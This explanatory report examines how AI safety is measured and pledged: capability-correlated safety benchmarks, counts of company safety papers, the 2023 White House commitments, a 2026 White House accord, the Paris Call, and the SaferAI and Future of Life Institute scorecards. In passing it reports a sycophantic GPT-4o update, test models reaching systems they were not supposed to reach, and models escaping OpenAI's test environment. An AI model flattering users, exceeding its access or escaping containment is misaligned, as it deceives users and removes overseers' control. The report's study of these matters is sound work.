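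The "around half" figure also depends on which benchmarks are counted. The study includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its creators hoped it would help research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Most developers report GPQA as a test of scientific knowledge, and its 77.7% correlation with capability is unsurprising. Leaving out benchmarks like this would make the problem look smaller, but TruthfulQA and ETHICS would still be part of it.

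### Better benchmarks

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability and try to design it for a low correlation. They also ask developers not to claim that a model is safer unless its safety has improved by more than its gain in capability would explain.

Their work on calibration shows how much a measure's design can matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error, another measure, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it is useful for comparing two training methods on one model but misleading for comparing a small model with a large one. *The Bitter Lesson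 for AI Safety Research*, a companion post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about "truthfulness", which can mix up accuracy, honesty and calibration.

Researchers could instead keep the old benchmarks and agree to compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this would last. They point to image recognition, where researchers proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later papers gradually stopped using them. When a benchmark is popular, everyone is under pressure to raise their score, and the simplest way is often to build a more capable model.

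They also describe how ordinary capability work gets labeled as safety research. Some of it gets the label because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Some researchers use the label to get grants, and companies use it to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching.

### What companies publish

Counts of "safety papers" need the same caution as safety benchmarks, which may mislabel capability as safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed count of company work. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.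 The model then put each of these into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. For most of their figures, they split the credit for a joint paper according to how many authors each institution had.

Their broad definition of safety includes bias, privacy and addictive chatbots as well as models that deceive people or seek power. By that definition, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

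The companies' safety work was concentrated in alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and in testing and evaluation. Both areas grew quickly from 2023. The study's charts, which don't give percentages, show little work on policy, AI agents or risks that arise after a product's release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026, using the same papers and reaching the same broad conclusion.

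They also searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with harm in actual use. Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers matched, or 4%, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578, or 6%. (Both totals reflect the split credit for joint papers.) The main topics were:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
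| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |

The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall and more than six times as many on misinformation, but the two groups published nearly the same number on hallucinations and other errors. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to study errors, because paying customers complain about wrong answers. They have less reason to publish evidence that their chatbots are addictive. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the methods behind the guardrails that cloud companies sell.

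The project that produced the study misread the 4% figure in its own summary. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) classes 96% of corporate "safety" outputs as work that stops before a product reaches the market. But the 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. Many papers that matched the search weren't safety papers either, since the study classed only 26% of the medical ones as safety papers. If the study's rates for each topic held for companies, very roughly one in eight of their safety papers would be about harms in use. That is still a small share, but it is about three times the 4% in the summary.

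It is also hard to separate work done before release from work done after it. Strauss and colleagues had two language models re-examine the testing papers, which classified between 15% and 35% of them as dealing substantively with deployed systems. Several papers on sycophancy were categorized as alignment.

### Does commerce crowd out research on catastrophe?

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and worry about human extinction have together pulled company research towards the model itself and away from what happens to its users. The published record doesn't show companies neglecting catastrophic risk under commercial pressure, although one might expect them to, because preventing a disaster that may never happen doesn't bring in sales.

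Research on catastrophic risk has grown in the wider field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019, with a narrower definition of safety that leaves out fairness and ordinary reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so at least 90% of the safety papers had no author from any of the three.

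The number of papers varies widely by topic, however. The count included 657 papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 on training models to behave as intended. There were 55 on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, nine on controlling models that might be working against their developers, and three on biological risk. Conference proceedings leave out blog posts and preprints, where much of the work on control appears, and researchers may have good reasons not to publish on biological weapons. Even so, the topics with more papers tend to be ones that also help companies improve their products.

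In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They found no company papers on the safety of groups of interacting AI systems, an area that academics and non-profits had begun to explore. They also identified three approaches that had few or no papers and where they didn't expect companies' incentives to do the research to improve much. So commercial incentives may be influencing which kinds of catastrophic risk research companies do, rather than pushing them away from catastrophic risk altogether.

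The alignment papers are the hardest to interpret. In Strauss and colleagues' study, the category includes both work on making a model helpful and work on stopping it from deceiving people. MT-Bench, a common test of whether a model gives people the answers they want, had a 78.7% correlation with capability in Ren and colleagues' study. A company paper that raised an MT-Bench score might therefore count as safety research in one study and as capability research in the other. The growth of alignment research is good evidence that companies publish more under that heading, but weaker evidence that they are doing more to prevent a catastrophe.

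The gap in research on everyday harms is better supported, though the choice of definitions can exaggerate it. Silva and Oduro found that direct harms to society came up in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. But they had to put each paper in a single class, and they defined ethics as the study of harms to people and groups, so a paper about such harms would usually have counted as ethics. The difference they found between the two fields is therefore partly a result of their definitions. Companies can also work on a harm in their products without publishing much about it. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that the field overlooks addiction and the loss of human skills, but it also observes that generative AI developers have treated discrimination and hate speech as a main safety concern from the start.

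Counting papers cannot establish how much a company spends on safety. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model judge the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share of safety work was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, contrary to the companies' reputations. Finke warned that the measure might have little to do with what people wanted to know. Readers soon pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site that carries many of its alignment posts. They also objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. If that work is missing from the total, safety's share of the published work is a poor measure of a company's priorities.

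### Safety scores in launch announcements

Companies announce new models with charts that compare their scores with those of older models or rivals. A safety benchmark fits easily into such a chart, and if scores on it rise with general capability, the newest model will usually score highest. A company can then make its new model look safer without inventing any results, by choosing such a benchmark and leaving out the correlation with capability.

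Google DeepMind made a choice of this kind with BBQ, a social bias benchmark, for Gemma, a family of open models it released in 2024. An ambiguous BBQ question might mention an old man and a young man at a bus stop and ask which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The "disambiguated" version adds a sentence that gives the answer, so a model can do well largely by reading carefully. BBQ includes this version as a comparison for the ambiguous one.

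Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of −37.3% with scores on the ambiguous questions and 76.8% with scores on the disambiguated ones. Google DeepMind reported disambiguated scores among Gemma's safety results, which Ren and colleagues call a mistake, though it may well have been an honest one. The score was accurate, but it mainly measured how well Gemma answered questions, not whether it was less prejudiced than other models.

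A company can also mislead by not running a test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it agreed with them about everything. The AI Disclosures Project's summary quotes OpenAI's review of the episode: "We also didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy." Ren and colleagues had reported the year before that sycophancy got worse as chat models became more capable, so a good general score should not have reassured anyone about it.

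Readers of a launch announcement can ask whether an equally capable model would have scored just as well without the new safety work. A company could answer by publishing the model's results before and after safety training, along with any safety tests on which it did worse than its predecessor. California's SB 53 usually wouldn't require this, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with safety frameworks, not truthfulness or bias scores.

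Some benchmark scores are now used for more than advertising. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses them to grade companies, and xAI has made an honesty score one of the thresholds in its safety framework. If a benchmark mostly tracked capability, building a bigger model would help a company get a better grade or meet its threshold.

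## The 2023 White House commitments and the pledges that followed

Once an AI company signs a pledge to a government, outsiders can compare its later conduct with the text. The first major pledges of this kind date from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

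The White House document was only three pages long. In plain words, each company promised to:

1. attack its own models to find dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming, and have outsiders do the same
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves, including thieves on its own staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
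5. develop watermarks or other ways to tell whether AI made a recording or an image
6. publish what its models can and can't do, and which uses suit them
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest problems, such as climate change and cancer

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company with weaker models could have signed it and released its next product without taking on any duties. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of the commitments, notes that the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 now covers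 some of those issues, so a company could argue that part of its pledge has expired.

### Which promises outsiders could check

The promise to reward people who report flaws is the easiest to check, because a company's published rules show whether it offers rewards and whether they cover its AI systems. Outsiders can also see whether a company has published a report on a model, and try its tool for recognising its own images. They can confirm that a company says it hired outside red-teamers, but the commitments set no minimum amount of testing, so an afternoon would be enough.

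Outsiders can see very little of how a company guards its weights or what it tells governments in private. The seventh commitment has a different problem, because it includes promises as broad as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues point out that this phrase could describe work as different as blocking sexual images of children and monitoring how young children use a company's chatbot.

Some of the promises covered what companies already did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, reported tests by outside experts and listed the model's limitations. The following month, the company began offering rewards for reports of security flaws. Companies also publicise what their models can do in order to sell them, with or without a pledge. The commitments on model weights and information sharing had more potential to change behaviour, but they were the hardest to check.

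### How the study scored companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored 16 companies on them. Public reporting had seven indicators, for example, and rewards for reporting flaws had two. A company got one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

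The researchers collected blog posts, technical papers, system cards and policies the companies had published by December 31, 2024. They used an AI search service to find documents they had missed, and read those documents themselves. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

Two of the four researchers separately scored every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and all four researchers discussed the other 117 until they agreed. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial, but the companies earned about half of the available points, so two people scoring at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which is a reason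 to be careful with small differences between companies.

### The scores

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
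| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average was 52%. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off to publish something, while the other companies had at least 15.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on carrying out safety commitments. They averaged 74%, against about 40% for the rest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case a high score is weak evidence that signing changed anything.

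Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

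Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, but each still got all four points for watermarking, as many as Apple got for all the commitments combined. Those eight companies' 32 points for watermarking were about an eighth of all the points in the study. Among the companies that did make such models, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

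The averages give only limited support to the idea that companies keep the promises outsiders can check. The average for watermarks fits that idea, but the average for rewards for reporting flaws was 34%, and half of the companies scored zero, even though such rewards are easy to check, cheap to offer and useful to publicise. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for its reward scheme but got no point because it didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

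### One company on one commitment

The lowest average, 17%, was for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This commitment has three indicators, and OpenAI's scores were:

| Indicator | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for model weights | 1 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 0 |
| Access to weights only for staff who need it | 1 |

OpenAI scored two points out of three. It had said that it kept a secure research environment and controlled who could get in, but the researchers found no statement from it about an insider-risk programme. Anthropic and Microsoft also scored two, and Anthropic was the only company to mention such a programme.

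That leaves Amazon and Google, which must have had one point each, because neither scored zero nor matched the leaders. The five companies together therefore had eight of the 48 available points, or 17%. (One passage in the published paper gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the companies' scores.)

This commitment also counts for little in the overall score. It accounts for three of the 30 indicators, while public reporting accounts for seven. If OpenAI had published nothing about protecting its weights, its total would have dropped only from 83% to 77%, and it would still have tied with Google for second place. For catastrophic risk, it seems that protecting weights should count for more than public reporting, since a thief with a dangerous model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

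### Disclosure is not the same as compliance

In that example, OpenAI's score would have fallen even if its security had stayed the same. The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it fails, and a company can also pass with a well-written page that doesn't show its safeguards work.

The researchers also gave companies credit for helpful steps when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with the child-protection organisations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But Wang and colleagues also say that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

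The researchers accept that companies may have complied without saying so. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and too much detail about security could help a thief. But the researchers argue that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency. A company can also raise its score by publishing more. Each of the three indicators on model weights was met by at least one company, so the researchers think the others could disclose more without weakening their security.

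This is a good answer to the complaint that the scoring is unfair, but it is not much help in judging how secure the weights are. The 17% figure shows that most companies told the public almost nothing about protecting their weights. Actual compliance could have been much better. It could also have been worse at the companies that scored well, since nobody tested their descriptions.

For the first anniversary of the commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signers, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing, flaw reporting or public reporting. That broadly matches their own results, but Heikkilä's findings also depend on what the companies chose to say.

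The scores are also two years old. SB 53 now requires large developers to disclose how they protect model weights, so they would probably score better on that today.

### What voluntary pledges can do

The best case for pledges like these is that governments can get them quickly, and from companies in countries with different laws. Companies can try several ways of meeting a goal before a legislature settles on one, and they can concentrate on the goal instead of on avoiding lawsuits. The 2023 commitments also outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in 2025.

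Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to voluntary pledges rather than rejecting them. Pledges should state a precise goal and what would count as meeting it. They should fit the company, because it makes little sense to ask one that hardly develops models to improve the security of its model weights. The public should also be able to verify them, for example through a report from each company, six months after it signs, on what it did differently because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken, though they don't say those steps were enough.

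### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September 2024 the Biden administration secured narrower pledges on the use of AI for image-based sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues, who recommend giving different companies different duties, note that these pledges did so. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the six companies.

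The accord is two pages long and much narrower than the 2023 commitments. It leaves out watermarks, bias and climate change, and concentrates on how companies supervise their strongest models. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up four layers of supervision:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
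- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Large companies check their accounts in a similar way, with staff who keep the books, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The emphasis on hacking arose because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in the months before the signing, that models under test had reached systems they were not supposed to reach.

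The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that the measures could later become law.

It also had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced five deadlines after a meeting with the companies. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns. The promises and deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the last column shows who could check them.

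| Deadline | Promise | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The board and the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Anyone, if the company names the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | Anyone |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The board and the auditor |
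| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | The board |

These promises are better than the 2023 ones in one respect, because people will be able to say that a company is late. The government's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, can also ask the companies for evidence at its meetings.

However, most of the promises are about setting up a process, and a company could meet all five deadlines without making a model any safer. It could hire an auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are internal, so one company's minimum may be far below another's. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of the five deadlines is for publishing their findings. The promise about the board is even weaker, since each company "will aim to" have the committee meet,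 according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company that misses a deadline won't be fined, so any penalty would be to its reputation. But if a large developer falsely claimed that an auditor was checking its controls on catastrophic risk, California could sue it under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

### The Paris Call

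On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the copy posted the next day, lists nine governments, including those of Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed the Paris Call, the accord and the 2023 commitments.

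Even the official copies differ in their signers and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. Canada described its list as still open to new signers. The Dutch copy and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not.

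The Paris Call covers more than the accord, and some of its language is stronger. Its signers commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation. That commitment depends on a national authority having such standards. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, where the federal government has relied on the voluntary accord.

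Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a document, but only people with access to its internal tests can tell what it left out. Signers also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Outsiders can see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed, but the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive".

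The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could comply by continuing whatever testing it already allowed, and if it allowed none, it could say outside testing wasn't appropriate.

Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms could matter a great deal if a model got out of control, and an evaluator with enough access could test them. The promise applies only to operations "within their control", so it doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both release downloadable models. On incidents, the signers only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new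 cooperation mechanism would help.

None of these promises has a deadline. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That criticism is plainly right about dates, and the qualifications on outside testing make it hard to show that a company has broken that promise. The six-month reports that Wang and colleagues recommended would be due in late March 2027 for the accord and in May 2027 for the Paris Call, but neither the White House's deadlines nor the Paris text includes one.

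## Two scorecards of company safety: SaferAI and the AI Safety Index

Two non-profits use scorecards to check companies' safety promises, and no company does well on either. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, scores the text of companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on a much wider range of conduct.

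### Marking the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. Its standards come from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power. By those standards, a company should first work out what could go wrong (risk identification). It should then decide how much risk it will accept and choose measurable warning signs (risk analysis and evaluation). Next, it should use safeguards to keep the risk below that limit (risk treatment). Finally, it should say who makes the decisions and who checks them (risk governance).

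These four dimensions each count for a quarter of the total score. They contain 65 criteria, which the researchers weighted by how important they thought each was. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%.

One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. A good statement might be "less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage". OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But the framework doesn't give the chance of such harm that OpenAI would accept, so the company scored 10%, and no other company scored higher.

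| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
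| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

These figures are from a 2026 revision, which changed the original results only slightly (Anthropic originally had 35%). The revision still covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, not the one that replaced it in February 2026.

Companies did best on saying how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten of the twelve got at least 50% there. On individual criteria, Anthropic got 100% for saying how often it tests its models, and OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and advises the company's leaders.

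The companies got their lowest marks on measures that matter a good deal for catastrophic risk. All twelve got zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. None got more than 10% for looking for kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet. The median mark for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got the highest mark, 50%, for promises to halt development when safeguards fall short, and the other eight got 25% or less.

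Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying others. On risk analysis it would score only 39%. The researchers suspect that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet, whereas board committees and internal auditors have a long history in banking and aviation.

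G42, an Emirati company, came third, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. G42's rank shows that a company can meet more of the criteria when it knows what they are, but not that G42 is safer than Google DeepMind. The researchers point out that companies whose models are further from the frontier may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

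### A promise nobody can break

The study gives lower marks to commitments that say "may" than to those that say "will". For example, in version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

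The word "may" in Google DeepMind's sentence allows the company to update a safety case without requiring it to. If users found a new way around a released model's safeguards, the company could update the safety case the next morning or leave it alone for a year, and either would be consistent with the sentence. The sentence doesn't specify who decides, what monitoring result would make an update necessary, or how quickly one would have to follow. Even an auditor with every internal email could not show a breach, because nothing the company could do would count as one.

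The Korean company Naver, by contrast, says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. An auditor could check that against a list of dates and test results. The difference matters legally because California can now fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and a company is much less exposed to such fines if its framework is full of sentences like Google DeepMind's.

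Companies have a legitimate reason to word their frameworks loosely, since nobody knows which safeguards will work on models that don't exist yet. Stelling and colleagues accept this and conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblowing policies, military contracts and lobbying. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

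Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They did not grade the indicators separately, and each expert decided how much weight to give each one. One could treat a lawsuit over a user's suicide as the most important fact about current harms, while another could rely mainly on benchmark scores. The institute converted the letters to numbers and averaged them for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

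The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 (C) | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 (D) | F |
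| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 (D) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 (D-) | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 (D) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 (D) | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | not graded | F |

In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition as its latest. The grades therefore don't reflect the escape of models from OpenAI's test environment that month, or the White House accord.

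Existential safety, which covers how companies prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest domain. The highest grade in the report's table is a D+, although the statement in its text that no company exceeds a C- suggests that at least one reached that grade. According to the panel, even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". They did better than the rest because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers.

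Some reviewers doubted that the research would be enough. One criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Finding signs of deception inside a model prevents harm only if the company then fixes the model or holds it back. The companies' promises to pause are therefore more important, and the panel found that those promises had weakened.

In the risk assessment domain, one reviewer accused companies of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade in this domain, a C+. It also noted that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm.

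### How 2.28 became a C

The Index uses the American grade-point scale, in which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on, with a plus or minus worth about a third of a grade. A C+ begins at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7. The institute seems to round down, because Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B-. OpenAI received a C for a score of 2.28, 0.02 short of a C+, although one passage in the results section gives its grade as a C+.

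OpenAI's letter grade fell between December and July because its score dropped by 0.03, from just above a grade boundary to just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but it kept its C. A change of 0.03 is far too small to show that OpenAI's overall conduct got worse. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, OpenAI's score would have been based on 42 grades, and lowering four of them by one step, such as from B to B-, would have reduced it by about 0.03. With fewer grades, fewer changes would have been enough. The panel also gained a member between editions, and the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, which could also have affected the score.

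Some category grades changed more than the overall grade. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, while its grade for current harms rose from C- to C, despite the new indicator on incidents. These grades are more informative about what changed at OpenAI than its overall grade. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell by about half a point each, which is much harder to attribute to a few reviewers' moods.

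### Weaker promises to pause

The panel's most serious finding about the leaders was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. Individual reviewers said that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor acts differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked.

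Stelling and colleagues provide some independent support. They note that Anthropic's new policy dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, though they credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length. They also found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, found that six companies' frameworks make comparisons like these, considering how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This can be sensible. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding a second one may protect nobody, and the more careful company loses business. But if every company makes such comparisons, the risk can keep growing without anyone breaking the rules. Under a hypothetical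 rule that let each company release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, ten releases at that limit would make the riskiest model about 2.6 times as risky as at the start.

Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, although one reviewer said that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and noted its provisions for outside review. Each reviewer chose the weights, so a company could drop the most important promise in its framework and still get a better grade for it.

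### Wording and conduct

SaferAI grades a company's framework on its promises alone. The Index's panel also considers what the company has done and what it says in public, including whether it supports safety laws. The two can differ widely on the same subject. SaferAI gave xAI's framework 75% on protection for staff who speak up, because the framework includes a promise to protect whistleblowers. The Index gave xAI an F for governance and accountability, the domain that includes whistleblowing. The panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

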